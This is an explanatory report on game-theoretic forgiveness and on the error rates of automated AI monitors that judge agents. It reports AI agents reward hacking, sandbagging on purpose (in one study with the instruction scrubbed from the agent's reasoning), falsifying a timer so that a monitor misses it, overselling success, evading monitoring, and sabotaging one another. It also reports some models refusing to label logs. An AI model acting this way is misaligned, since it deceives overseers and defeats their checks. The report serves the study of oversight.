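# Forgiveness and error tolerance when automated monitors judge other agents as defectors

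## What is a false accusation in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, a false accusation is a verdict of defection against an agent that cooperated. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. To defect is to withhold cooperation for private gain when the other side had reason to expect it. Many agents cooperate only with those who cooperate in return, so they need to know who has cooperated. Increasingly, they learn this from an automated monitor, which is software (sometimes itself an AI model) that reads records of what agents did and judges whether they defected. When the monitor falsely accuses an agent, that agent loses cooperation it had earned, and it may mistake the loss for an attack and defect in response.

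### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to defect. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
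| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defection scores higher in both columns, 5 against 3 and 1 against 0. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 by cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds a version about trade, which is closer to the subject of this report. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each decides separately whether to hand over a cap. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same holds for Rose, so they do not trade, even though both would be better off if they did.

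The donation game is simpler, with two numbers instead of four. One agent can give up c so that another gains b, where b is larger than c. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and both agents can give in the same round. If both give, each nets 2. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. If neither gives, both get nothing. These payoffs fall in the same order as in the table, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. It is a convenient one because cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by exactly 1, whatever the partner does.

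### Why repetition and reputation help

In a single round, a self-interested agent gives nothing. Repetition changes this because a partner can respond in later rounds, but only if nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that the game stops after round 100, both will defect in that round because defection has no later consequences. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect what happens in round 100, so both will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

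In 1950, the mathematician John Nash distinguished fixed-length games from open-ended ones when he commented on an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two RAND Corporation researchers who had a pair of colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Nash saw two equivalent ways to read an open-ended game. Either each round has a fixed chance of being the last, or the players discount later payoffs at a fixed rate of interest. One number, the discount factor δ, represents both. On the first reading, δ = 0.95 means there is a 95% chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts 20 rounds on average.

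The best-known strategy for such a game is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last observed move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. In the donation game, an agent that withholds one gift from a tit-for-tat partner and then goes back to giving saves 1 now but loses a gift worth 3 in the next round. After discounting, that loss is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Tit-for-tat therefore makes cheating once a net loss whenever δb is larger than c.

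Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which an agent responds to how a partner treated it, whereas under indirect reciprocity an agent responds to how the partner treated others. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) explains that in large groups, indirect reciprocity gives an agent that cares about its reputation a reason to cooperate even with someone it will probably never meet again. The group then needs a social norm made up of an action rule, which sets how an agent treats partners with good and bad reputations, and an assessment rule, which updates an agent's reputation after each act. It also needs reliable information about interactions between third parties, which most agents cannot witness.

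### Four ways to the same log entry

The word "observed" matters in the definition of tit-for-tat. For example, two software agents might trade every hour. Agent A, which belongs to a forecasting company, sends Agent B a file of fresh weather readings. In return, Agent B, which belongs to a laboratory, lends A ten minutes of computing time. A monitor reads the transfer logs and writes one line per agent per hour into a ledger. At ten o'clock, it writes "defected" for A.

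A may have defected, with its program withholding the readings to sell them elsewhere. But A's program may equally have issued the command to send, and a full disk then stopped the transfer halfway. This is an implementation error, where an agent means to cooperate but the action fails. (For a software agent, "means to" need only refer to the action its program selected.) The whole file may also have reached B, but the logging software dropped the closing record, so the monitor saw an unfinished transfer. This is a perception error, where the action went as intended but the observer misread it. Or the monitor may have registered a complete transfer but then entered another supplier's failure in A's record. This is an assessment error, where the observer saw the action correctly but reached the wrong verdict.

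| Cause | Choice of A's program | Did B get the file? | What the monitor saw | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defection | Keep the file | No | No complete transfer | Defected |
| Implementation error | Send the file | No | No complete transfer | Defected |
| Perception error | Send the file | Yes | No complete transfer | Defected |
| Assessment error | Send the file | Yes | Complete transfer | Defected |

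A third agent that reads only the ledger cannot tell these cases apart. B knows whether it has the file, so it can catch the monitor's mistakes, but from its side it cannot distinguish a full disk from a broken promise.

Strictly, only perception errors and assessment errors produce false accusations. After an implementation error, the monitor correctly identifies what the agent did and is mistaken only about why. A more accurate monitor therefore makes fewer false accusations but doesn't prevent implementation errors, such as those caused by a full disk.

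Perception and assessment errors are harder to distinguish, and often there is little need to. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) illustrates the difference with an observer that cooperates with everyone and thinks well of everyone, whatever they do. Misreading an action does not change this observer's opinion, but an assessment error does. Where nearly everyone is in good standing, however, judgments depend heavily on the observed act, and the two errors do much the same damage.

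Monitors also miss defections, judging that an agent cooperated when it defected. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that defectors have an incentive to cause this error by misrepresenting what they did. A miss rate measured on agents that hide nothing is therefore probably too low for agents that hide their defections.

### Who monitors, and who sees the verdict

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the monitor's role. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor is one agent's private sensor. B runs its own software over its own logs and decides alone what to do. A mistake then affects only the dealings between A and B, at least at first.

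A monitor can also serve as a shared referee, whose verdicts many agents consult while each decides for itself how to respond. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment with such a referee. In it, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. A referee's mistake affects every agent that relies on it, though an agent with its own records can still discount the verdict.

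That last protection disappears when the monitor itself imposes sanctions. A sanction is any loss an agent suffers because of a verdict, such as withheld cooperation, a fine, suspension, or removal. If a marketplace's monitoring software suspends A's account as soon as it records "defected", B may know that the file arrived and still be unable to trade with A.

Which of these roles is available depends largely on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Where one organisation governs every agent, its monitor can suspend any of them. Where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, a referee has whatever powers the agreement grants. Open environments have no central authority, so an agent relies mostly on its own sensor and any reputation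 systems that exist. The report also warns that agent identities are transient, which weakens deterrents such as dismissal or liability. A defector can shed its bad record by returning under a new name, while an honest agent that keeps its name suffers the full consequences of a false record.

Game theorists also distinguish between public and private monitoring. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same verdict. Glynatsi and colleagues assume public monitoring in their model, where everyone's reputation is either good or bad, all agents always agree on it, and no individual can alter the mechanism that updates it. Under private monitoring, each agent holds its own verdict, which can differ from the others'. Le and Baek model this with a separate entry for every pair of agents, recording what the first thinks of the second.

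A public verdict can still be wrong. Suppose a monitor falsely accuses honest agents 5% of the time. If all agents share its verdict, they never disagree, but in one round out of twenty they all treat the same honest agent as a defector. If two agents each run such a monitor and the errors are independent, they disagree about an honest agent in 9.5% of rounds (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and both accuse it in only one round out of 400. Independence is a strong assumption for software, though. Reid and colleagues observe that many running copies of one design can reproduce a single flaw across a whole population. Monitors built on the same model may well make the same mistakes at the same time.

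A can read a public verdict and, if a procedure exists, dispute it. Under private monitoring, A may learn of the accusation only when B's computing time fails to arrive, which looks to A like an unprovoked defection by B.

### A running example

One set of numbers makes it possible to compare remedies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | Benefit of a cooperative act to its recipient | 3 |
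| c | Cost of that act to its giver | 1 |
| α | False accusation rate: chance of a verdict of defection after cooperation | 0.05 |
| β | Miss rate: chance of a verdict of cooperation after defection | 0.10 |
| δ | Discount factor: weight of the next round, or chance that it happens | 0.95 |

The two error rates are round figures for arithmetic and do not describe any particular product.

A monitor this fallible still deters defection. Suppose that after each verdict of defection, the accused loses exactly one gift in the next round. An agent that cooperates has a 5% chance of that loss, and an agent that defects has a 90% chance. Defecting saves 1 but raises the chance of losing 2.85 by 85 percentage points, an expected loss of about 2.42, so cooperating is still better by a wide margin.

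The errors do lower honest agents' payoffs. Over dealings that last 20 rounds on average, each agent can expect one false accusation, and the chance that at least one of two honest partners is falsely accused in any given round is 9.75%. If every accusation led only to a single withheld gift, each partner would give in 95% of rounds and average 1.9 per round instead of 2, a tolerable loss of 5%. This assumes that nobody treats the withheld gift as a new offence. Plain tit-for-tat does, so one mistake can start a long run of retaliation.

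### Where AI agents already meet as peers

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that runs in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. Most agents still work alone or under a single owner. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents to each other by design. The encounters they describe are mostly incidental. Agents that work for different people in one company encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' personal agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

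Protocols for deliberate dealings between agents are more developed. Google launched the Agent-to-Agent protocol in April 2025. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI agents want to shop for you*, an agent uses it to find another agent capable of a task, assign the task and track progress to completion. Another protocol, x402, lets a program pay for each request it makes to another program. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, claims more than 169 million x402 payments in the first year and a recent average of about thirty cents per payment. If these figures are roughly right, human review of each disputed transaction would cost far more than the transaction is worth, so an automated verdict will often be the only one available.

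Agents have also bargained on behalf of people. In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 employees each had an agent in a closed marketplace, and the agents made 186 deals worth roughly $4,000 in total, according to the newsletter article *Machines that decide, negotiate, and pay #94*. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, drew 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The number of registrations does not measure how many of these agents deal with the same partner twice.

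Misplaced suspicion has already appeared in tests. Prompted by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. In every model tested, the copies quickly took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them, though each was following its own instructions and none had set out to obstruct anyone. The copies correctly saw the interference but misjudged the reason for it. They had no referee to consult and, in Anthropic's phrase about agents entering a market, "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

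## How often do automated monitors accuse agents that did nothing wrong?

Whoever runs a monitor partly chooses its false accusation rate, because most AI monitors give each record a suspicion score and the operator decides how high a score counts as an accusation. In the most detailed public tests, researchers set this threshold so that monitors flagged 5% of innocent runs, and the strongest models caught roughly 80% to 98% of the misconduct. Even with a monitor this good, most accusations are false when misconduct is rare.

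*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for AI monitors, measures the miss rate β and the false accusation rate α from the running example, and calls α the false alarm rate. The share of accusations that are wrong differs from both rates because it also depends on how common misbehaviour is.

In the available tests, agents write software, do research or serve customers, and the typical offence is cheating on a task or misreporting the result. None of the tests has agents exchanging gifts, so these offences are the closest thing to defection that has been measured.

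### METR's labelled transcripts

Measuring a monitor's errors requires records whose correct verdicts are already known. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a collection of these called MALT. It holds 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and staff read 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed some suspect behaviour. The other 8,229 are presumed benign.

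The suspect behaviour is mostly reward hacking (exploiting the task to get a high score instead of doing it) or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Natural sandbagging was even rarer, so METR instructed a model to sandbag and had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the recorded reasoning.

The monitor is a language model that reads the transcript in chunks, each preceded by the first five messages so that the task is clear, and returns a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The running example's α of 5% matches the rate a real evaluator uses, and its β of 10% is slightly optimistic.

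Some misses were glaring. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock so the scoring software measured a thousandth of the true running time. The model o4-mini gave that run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

These results also come from a fairly easy version of the problem. METR tested whether its monitors could separate runs with the relevant misconduct from entirely benign ones, and left runs with other odd behaviour out of the main comparison. A marketplace monitor would have to judge those runs too.

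### The Hall and Thompson pilot

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests in October 2026 with five auditing models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came from the original study, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were new. They kept the prompt close to the original to make the results comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, though Hall and Thompson suspect that they would have done so with a reworded prompt. The rerun also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

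OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news article about the pilot, reports that at a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, while detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. GPT-5 was also the best monitor in the original study, where the top figure for reward hacking was 87%. Neither number is very firm because there were so few natural examples to test on.

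The results look worse when scaled up. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the accusations would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, because false alarms multiply as the auditor gets stricter. However, they find the auditors extremely useful for estimating the average rate of misbehaviour.

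### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores every action from 0 to 10. The middle row below is the running example, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

| Score that triggers an accusation | Defections caught | Cooperative acts falsely flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or more | 60% | 1% |
| 7 or more | 90% | 5% |
| 4 or more | 98% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 catches another 8% of defections but quadruples the false accusations. Raising it to 9 removes most false accusations but lets 40% of defections go unnoticed. No row in the table has both the 98% detection rate and the 1% false accusation rate.

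The AUROC, a common summary of the whole trade-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty run scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best monitors on MALT reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds, and METR sees significant room for improvement where only a very small number of false positives is acceptable. Its monitors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If nearly every run gets one extreme or the other, moving the threshold between them changes few verdicts.

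Whether a false pass or a false fail is the safer error depends on what the verdict is for. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, compared four AI judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. Its default judge, a Claude Sonnet model, passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the people had failed. The benchmark's developers preferred this strict judge because it makes the published success rates too low rather than too high. That is sensible for a benchmark, where an unfair fail does the agent no harm. If each fail brought a suspension, the same strictness would get some agents suspended even though they had done the job.

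The trade-off is fixed for a given monitor, but a different monitor can make fewer errors of both kinds. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), language-model judges were poor at spotting agents that announced success when the task had failed. Simple classifiers that count words found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review.

### When defection is rare

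An agent deciding whether to punish needs to know how likely an accusation is to be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict misconduct, gives the standard formula. If π is the share of actions that are defections, then in this report's symbols

share of accusations that are correct = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of defections and falsely flags 5% of cooperative acts. If 1% of 10,000 actions are defections, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 defections and falsely flags 495 of the 9,900 cooperative acts. This means 495 of its 585 accusations, or about 85%, are wrong.

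| Share of actions that are defections | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. At 1% defection, α would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of its accusations to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten. In the invented example, the stricter threshold of 9 would raise the share of accusations that are correct from 15% to 38%, and the looser threshold of 4 would lower it to about 5%.

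The same arithmetic applies to published results. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), 94% of a monitor's accusations of deception matched human judgments. The monitor also flagged 11% of the answers that annotators judged honest, and its accusations were mostly correct only because about two thirds of the sample was deceptive. If 1% of the answers had been deceptive, the same error rates would have made only about 7% of accusations correct.

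Real rates of misconduct vary a lot. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks, but eventually in every run of one task from another set. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in another 2% or so. If 2% of runs were guilty, 27% of the accusations made by the monitor in the running example would be correct. The pilot's scaled-up ratio of 3,000 false alarms per 2,000 catches also fits this range. If the auditors still flagged 5% of innocent runs and caught 80% to 98% of guilty ones, that ratio would mean that 3% to 4% of runs were guilty.

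The rate at which agents actually cheat may be falling. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When fewer agents cheat, each accusation is more likely to be false unless the monitors also improve. Reciprocity has the same problem, because as the threat of punishment deters more defection, a larger share of punishments falls on cooperators, until every accusation is false in a group where everyone cooperates.

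Estimating prevalence is easier because an operator can subtract the errors. If the monitor flags 13.5% of all actions, the estimated defection rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, even though nobody knows which accusations are false. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI judges of transaction agents, argues for a similar correction, using a judge's measured miss rate to adjust the quality figures it produces. When defection is rare, a small error in α can badly distort the estimate. At 1% defection the monitor flags 5.85% of actions, and an operator who took α to be 4% instead of 5% would estimate a defection rate of just over 2%, about twice the true rate.

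### Why the same agents get accused again

An α of 5% is an average. Every honest agent could face a 5% risk each round, or the monitor could flag the same one in ten honest agents half the time and never flag the others. Over 20 rounds, each agent it flags would receive about ten false accusations.

Unfamiliar but legitimate behaviour is one likely cause of false accusations. MALT has a label for agents that give up with ample resources left, and one agent given this label had used only half of its allowance on a task that others had completed. An agent might do that to hide its ability, or because it had sensibly concluded that its approach was not working. METR warns that models can fit several of its labels for benign reasons. An agent whose normal behaviour resembles an offence will trigger the monitor every time it works.

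Missing context also causes false accusations. In the weather-data example, B's laboratory might have asked A to pause deliveries for a day. A monitor that reads only transfer logs would record a defection for each hour of the pause. More context helps with some kinds of misbehavior more than others. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from its monitors, the monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly any worse at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code itself.

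Monitors can also misjudge agents because of how they read transcripts. After a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these analysis agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The investigators also warned, in a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, that the model would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. This leads a monitor to miss a guilty agent's defection, but it could also lead the monitor to accuse an innocent agent if it reads the log of a partner that wrongly believes it is being sabotaged.

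Training can make a monitor more likely to accuse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model it was investigating. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. To keep false positives low, they had to base the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations and include some training cases with nothing to find.

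Monitors built on the same model may share all these habits, so a second opinion from a copy adds less than it seems to. Different models disagree on some answers. *Confidently Deceptive* gave 600 answers to three more judges from different companies, and they matched the original monitor's verdict on 70% to 82% of them. The study had no independent record of which answers were deceptive, so the judges may have been wrong even where they agreed. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a GPT judge passed runs by GPT models slightly less often than a Gemini judge did, the opposite of the feared bias towards a judge's own model family.

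### Human labels are imperfect too

All these error rates are measured against human verdicts, but people disagree about what agents did. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people independently labelled errors in failed agent runs and agreed on 87% of decisions. Most possible errors are absent from most runs, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 between the two people, and averaged 0.54 between an AI labeller and each of them.

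Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an AI judge with a mechanical rule, both checking whether an agent's records supported its answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the judge approved only 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%, and two unrelated checkers with those approval rates would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.09.

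People seem to agree more about whether an agent finished a task than about whether it behaved badly. The three annotators in *MM-ToolSandBox* reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether agents passed or failed, while annotators judging misconduct for *PreAct-Bench* reached 0.47 on a similar scale. Judging defection is closer to judging misconduct, because it involves what a partner had reason to expect.

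Wrong labels distort the measured α. METR estimates that 6% of the labels on its unreviewed, presumably benign transcripts are wrong. A perfect monitor tested on those transcripts would flag the mislabelled 6% and appear to make false accusations, so the published results use only the reviewed runs. People who review alarms also make mistakes, and if they know that most alarms are false, they have a reason to dismiss the next one. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a case in which reviewers of AI training environments sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use.

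## How much forgiveness keeps one false accusation from ending cooperation?

Under the running example's monitor, two honest agents that play tit-for-tat end up cooperating in 67% of rounds. If each overlooks 30% of the defections that the monitor reports, the figure rises to about 91%, and each can overlook up to about 59% before its partner gains by cheating. These calculations assume that both agents act only on the monitor's verdicts and that its errors are independent.

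### From one misread gift to mutual defection

In the table, A and B both play tit-for-tat, and the monitor makes two mistakes.

| Round | A | B | Monitor's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives | Gives | Reads A's gift as a defection |
| 2 | Gives | Withholds | None |
| 3 | Withholds | Gives | None |
| 4 | Gives | Withholds | Reads A's gift as a defection |
| 5 | Withholds | Withholds | None |
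| 6 | Withholds | Withholds | None |

In round 2, B withholds a gift to punish a defection that never happened. The monitor correctly reports that B withheld, so A withholds in round 3, while B goes back to giving because A gave in round 2. The two then take turns punishing each other. Each gains 3 in one round and loses 1 in the next, so each averages 1 per round instead of 2. After the mistake in round 4, neither gives anything.

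It takes two mistakes to make both agents defect in the same round because the game contains two separate threads of copied moves. A's move in round 1 determines B's in round 2, which determines A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts the other thread. A mistake changes only the thread it falls in, so one mistake leaves one thread of giving and one of defecting, and the agents alternate. The mistake in round 4 happened to hit the thread of giving. If the monitor had instead missed B's defection in that round, the other thread would have returned to giving, and both agents would have given in round 5.

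Implementation errors have the same effect. *Include noise*, a documentation page for the Axelrod-Python software library, which runs these games, gives an example in which a flipped move in round 4 makes two tit-for-tat players alternate between cooperating and defecting. Another flipped move locks them into mutual defection from round 8.

If tit-for-tat agents take turns to move, each copies the other's last move, so a single mistake is enough to make both defect. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studied this version with the running example's benefit and cost, a 5% error rate and games of 100 moves. When one of two tit-for-tat players defected by accident, both kept defecting until the next accident. A strategy named Forgiver returned to cooperation in three rounds.

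### Long-run cooperation under tit-for-tat

The monitor spoils a good thread with probability α in each round, so a good thread lasts 1/α = 20 rounds on average. A bad thread lasts 1/β = 10 rounds on average, because only a missed defection repairs it. Each thread is therefore good for 20 of every 30 rounds, and each agent gives two thirds of the time.

An equation gives the same result. Suppose an agent gives with probability x in one round. Its partner gives in the next round if the monitor correctly reports a gift or misses a defection, which has probability (1 − α)x + β(1 − x). In the long run this must equal x, so

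long-run cooperation rate = β / (α + β).

Under tit-for-tat, missed defections raise the cooperation rate because the miss rate is in the numerator. If the two error rates are equal, the cooperation rate is 50%, however small they are. If the monitor never misses a defection, the cooperation rate is zero, because nothing restores cooperation after a false accusation. In the running example, improving the monitor so that it misses 1% of defections instead of 10% would cut cooperation from 67% to 17%.

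*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) shows that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section's table and equal error rates, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss, instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a general formula for this payoff, which depends only on the ratio of the two error rates.

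The "arbitrarily low" result holds only in the long run, and many dealings end well before that. Each round, the gap between the current cooperation rate and the long-run rate is multiplied by 1 − α − β, which is 0.85 in the running example. Cooperation falls from 100% to 73% within ten rounds. Over dealings that last 20 rounds on average, cooperation averages 75%, and each agent earns about 1.51 per round instead of 2. If both error rates were 0.1%, the long-run rate would be 50%, but cooperation would average 98% over the same dealings.

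### Rules that never forgive

A grim strategy cooperates until it observes one defection and then defects forever. If both agents are grim and see the same verdicts, the first false accusation against either of them ends cooperation permanently. The chance of a false accusation against at least one of them is 9.75% per round, so cooperation lasts about ten rounds on average if nothing else stops it, and has a 13% chance of surviving 20 rounds.

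Since the dealings may end before the first false accusation, two honest grim agents can expect about 7 cooperative rounds out of an average of 20. Each earns about 0.70 per round, less than half of what tit-for-tat earns under the same monitor. Grim's threat is also much larger than necessary, because the risk of losing a single gift already deters defection.

*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games where players can keep revising their planned actions until a deadline. Earlier methods for these games all relied on the grim strategy, under which an accidental deviation brings retaliation until the deadline. The paper compares this strategy with limited retaliation, which could keep payoffs high when players sometimes made mistakes.

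### Adding forgiveness

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after an observed cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, but also cooperates with probability g after an observed defection. Forgiveness makes feuds rarer, because a false accusation now spoils a thread with probability α(1 − g) instead of α. It also makes them shorter. A bad thread recovers if the monitor misses the defection or if the partner forgives it, which has probability β + (1 − β)g. The long-run rate becomes

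cooperation rate = [β + (1 − β)g] / [α(1 − g) + β + (1 − β)g].

At g = 0.3, this is 0.37 / 0.405, or about 91%. The last column of the next table shows the discounted loss an agent can expect in the next round from defecting once. Defecting saves 1, so an agent gains from it whenever that loss is below 1.

| Forgiveness g | Long-run cooperation | Average length of a feud | Expected loss from one defection |
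| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 10 rounds | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 5.3 rounds | 2.18 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 2.7 rounds | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1.8 rounds | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 1.4 rounds | 0.73 |

Forgiving 30% of observed defections recovers about three quarters of the cooperation that tit-for-tat loses. Raising the forgiveness rate from 50% to 70% adds only two percentage points of cooperation and removes the deterrent against defection.

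Randomness in a strategy also affects how well cooperation survives errors. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) modelled populations whose strategies react only to the partner's last move. When the strategies were deterministic, any implementation error wiped out the advantage that repetition gives to cooperators. When they were probabilistic, the advantage declined gradually as errors became more common.

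Forgiving at random has the same effect as using a more lenient monitor. With g = 0.3, an agent responds as a plain tit-for-tat player would if its monitor had a false accusation rate of 3.5% and a miss rate of 37%. In the invented example from the previous section, the strictest threshold gave a false accusation rate of 1% and a miss rate of 40%. Plain tit-for-tat with that threshold would reach 98% cooperation, compared with 91% for random forgiveness. The deterrent would be almost the same, with an expected loss of 1.68 instead of 1.70. So an agent that can see suspicion scores does better to overlook the weakest accusations than to overlook accusations at random. This only works if the scores vary, and METR's monitors mostly gave scores at the two extremes.

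### How much forgiveness still deters

If A gives, B gives in the next round with probability 1 − α(1 − g). If A withholds, B gives with probability β + (1 − β)g. The difference between them is (1 − g)(1 − α − β), so by withholding, A saves c now and loses an expected δb(1 − g)(1 − α − β) in the next round. Cooperation pays as long as the loss is at least as large as the saving, which means that g can be at most

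g = 1 − c / [δb(1 − α − β)].

In the running example, this is 1 − 1 / (0.95 × 3 × 0.85), or about 0.59. The test is the same in every round because B responds only to the latest verdict.

Molander derived a limit of this kind for the general prisoner's dilemma without discounting, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at it again in 1992. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves report it, the right amount of forgiveness is close to the smaller of

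(2R − S − T) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

The left-hand expression is the most forgiveness that still deters a partner from defecting once and then going back to cooperation. The right-hand expression is the most that still deters a partner from defecting forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they come to 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is the smaller value, 1/3. In the donation game both reduce to 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 for the running example. Discounting and the monitor's errors lower that limit from 0.67 to 0.59.

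Nowak and Sigmund found the same number by simulating evolution. They took 99 randomly chosen strategies, each defined by its chances of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection, and added a nearly perfect tit-for-tat. All 100 began with equal shares of the population, and those shares then grew or shrank according to payoff. At first the strategy closest to always defecting seemed to be driving out the rest. Then the near-tit-for-tat spread, and much later it gave way to the strategy closest to always returning cooperation and forgiving a third of defections. Tit-for-tat seems to have been needed to clear out the defectors before this generous strategy could do well. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves later proved that a simplified version with three strategies can end the same way, as long as the generous players don't forgive too much.

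The best amount of forgiveness also depends on who meets whom. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Patrick Grim (1996) found that forgiving even more than 1/3 of defections does well when the players are spread out in space.

### Why a bad monitor is hard to forgive

A less accurate monitor creates more feuds, so agents need more forgiveness to keep cooperating. But its verdicts depend less on what an agent did, so each increase in forgiveness weakens deterrence more. In the table, the miss rate stays at 10% while the false accusation rate varies.

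| False accusation rate | Forgiveness needed for 95% cooperation | Most forgiveness that still deters | Cooperation at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 85% |

Once the monitor falsely accuses more than about 7.6% of cooperators, no amount of forgiveness achieves 95% cooperation and still deters cheating. If the two error rates add up to more than about 65%, even tit-for-tat with no forgiveness fails to deter cheating.

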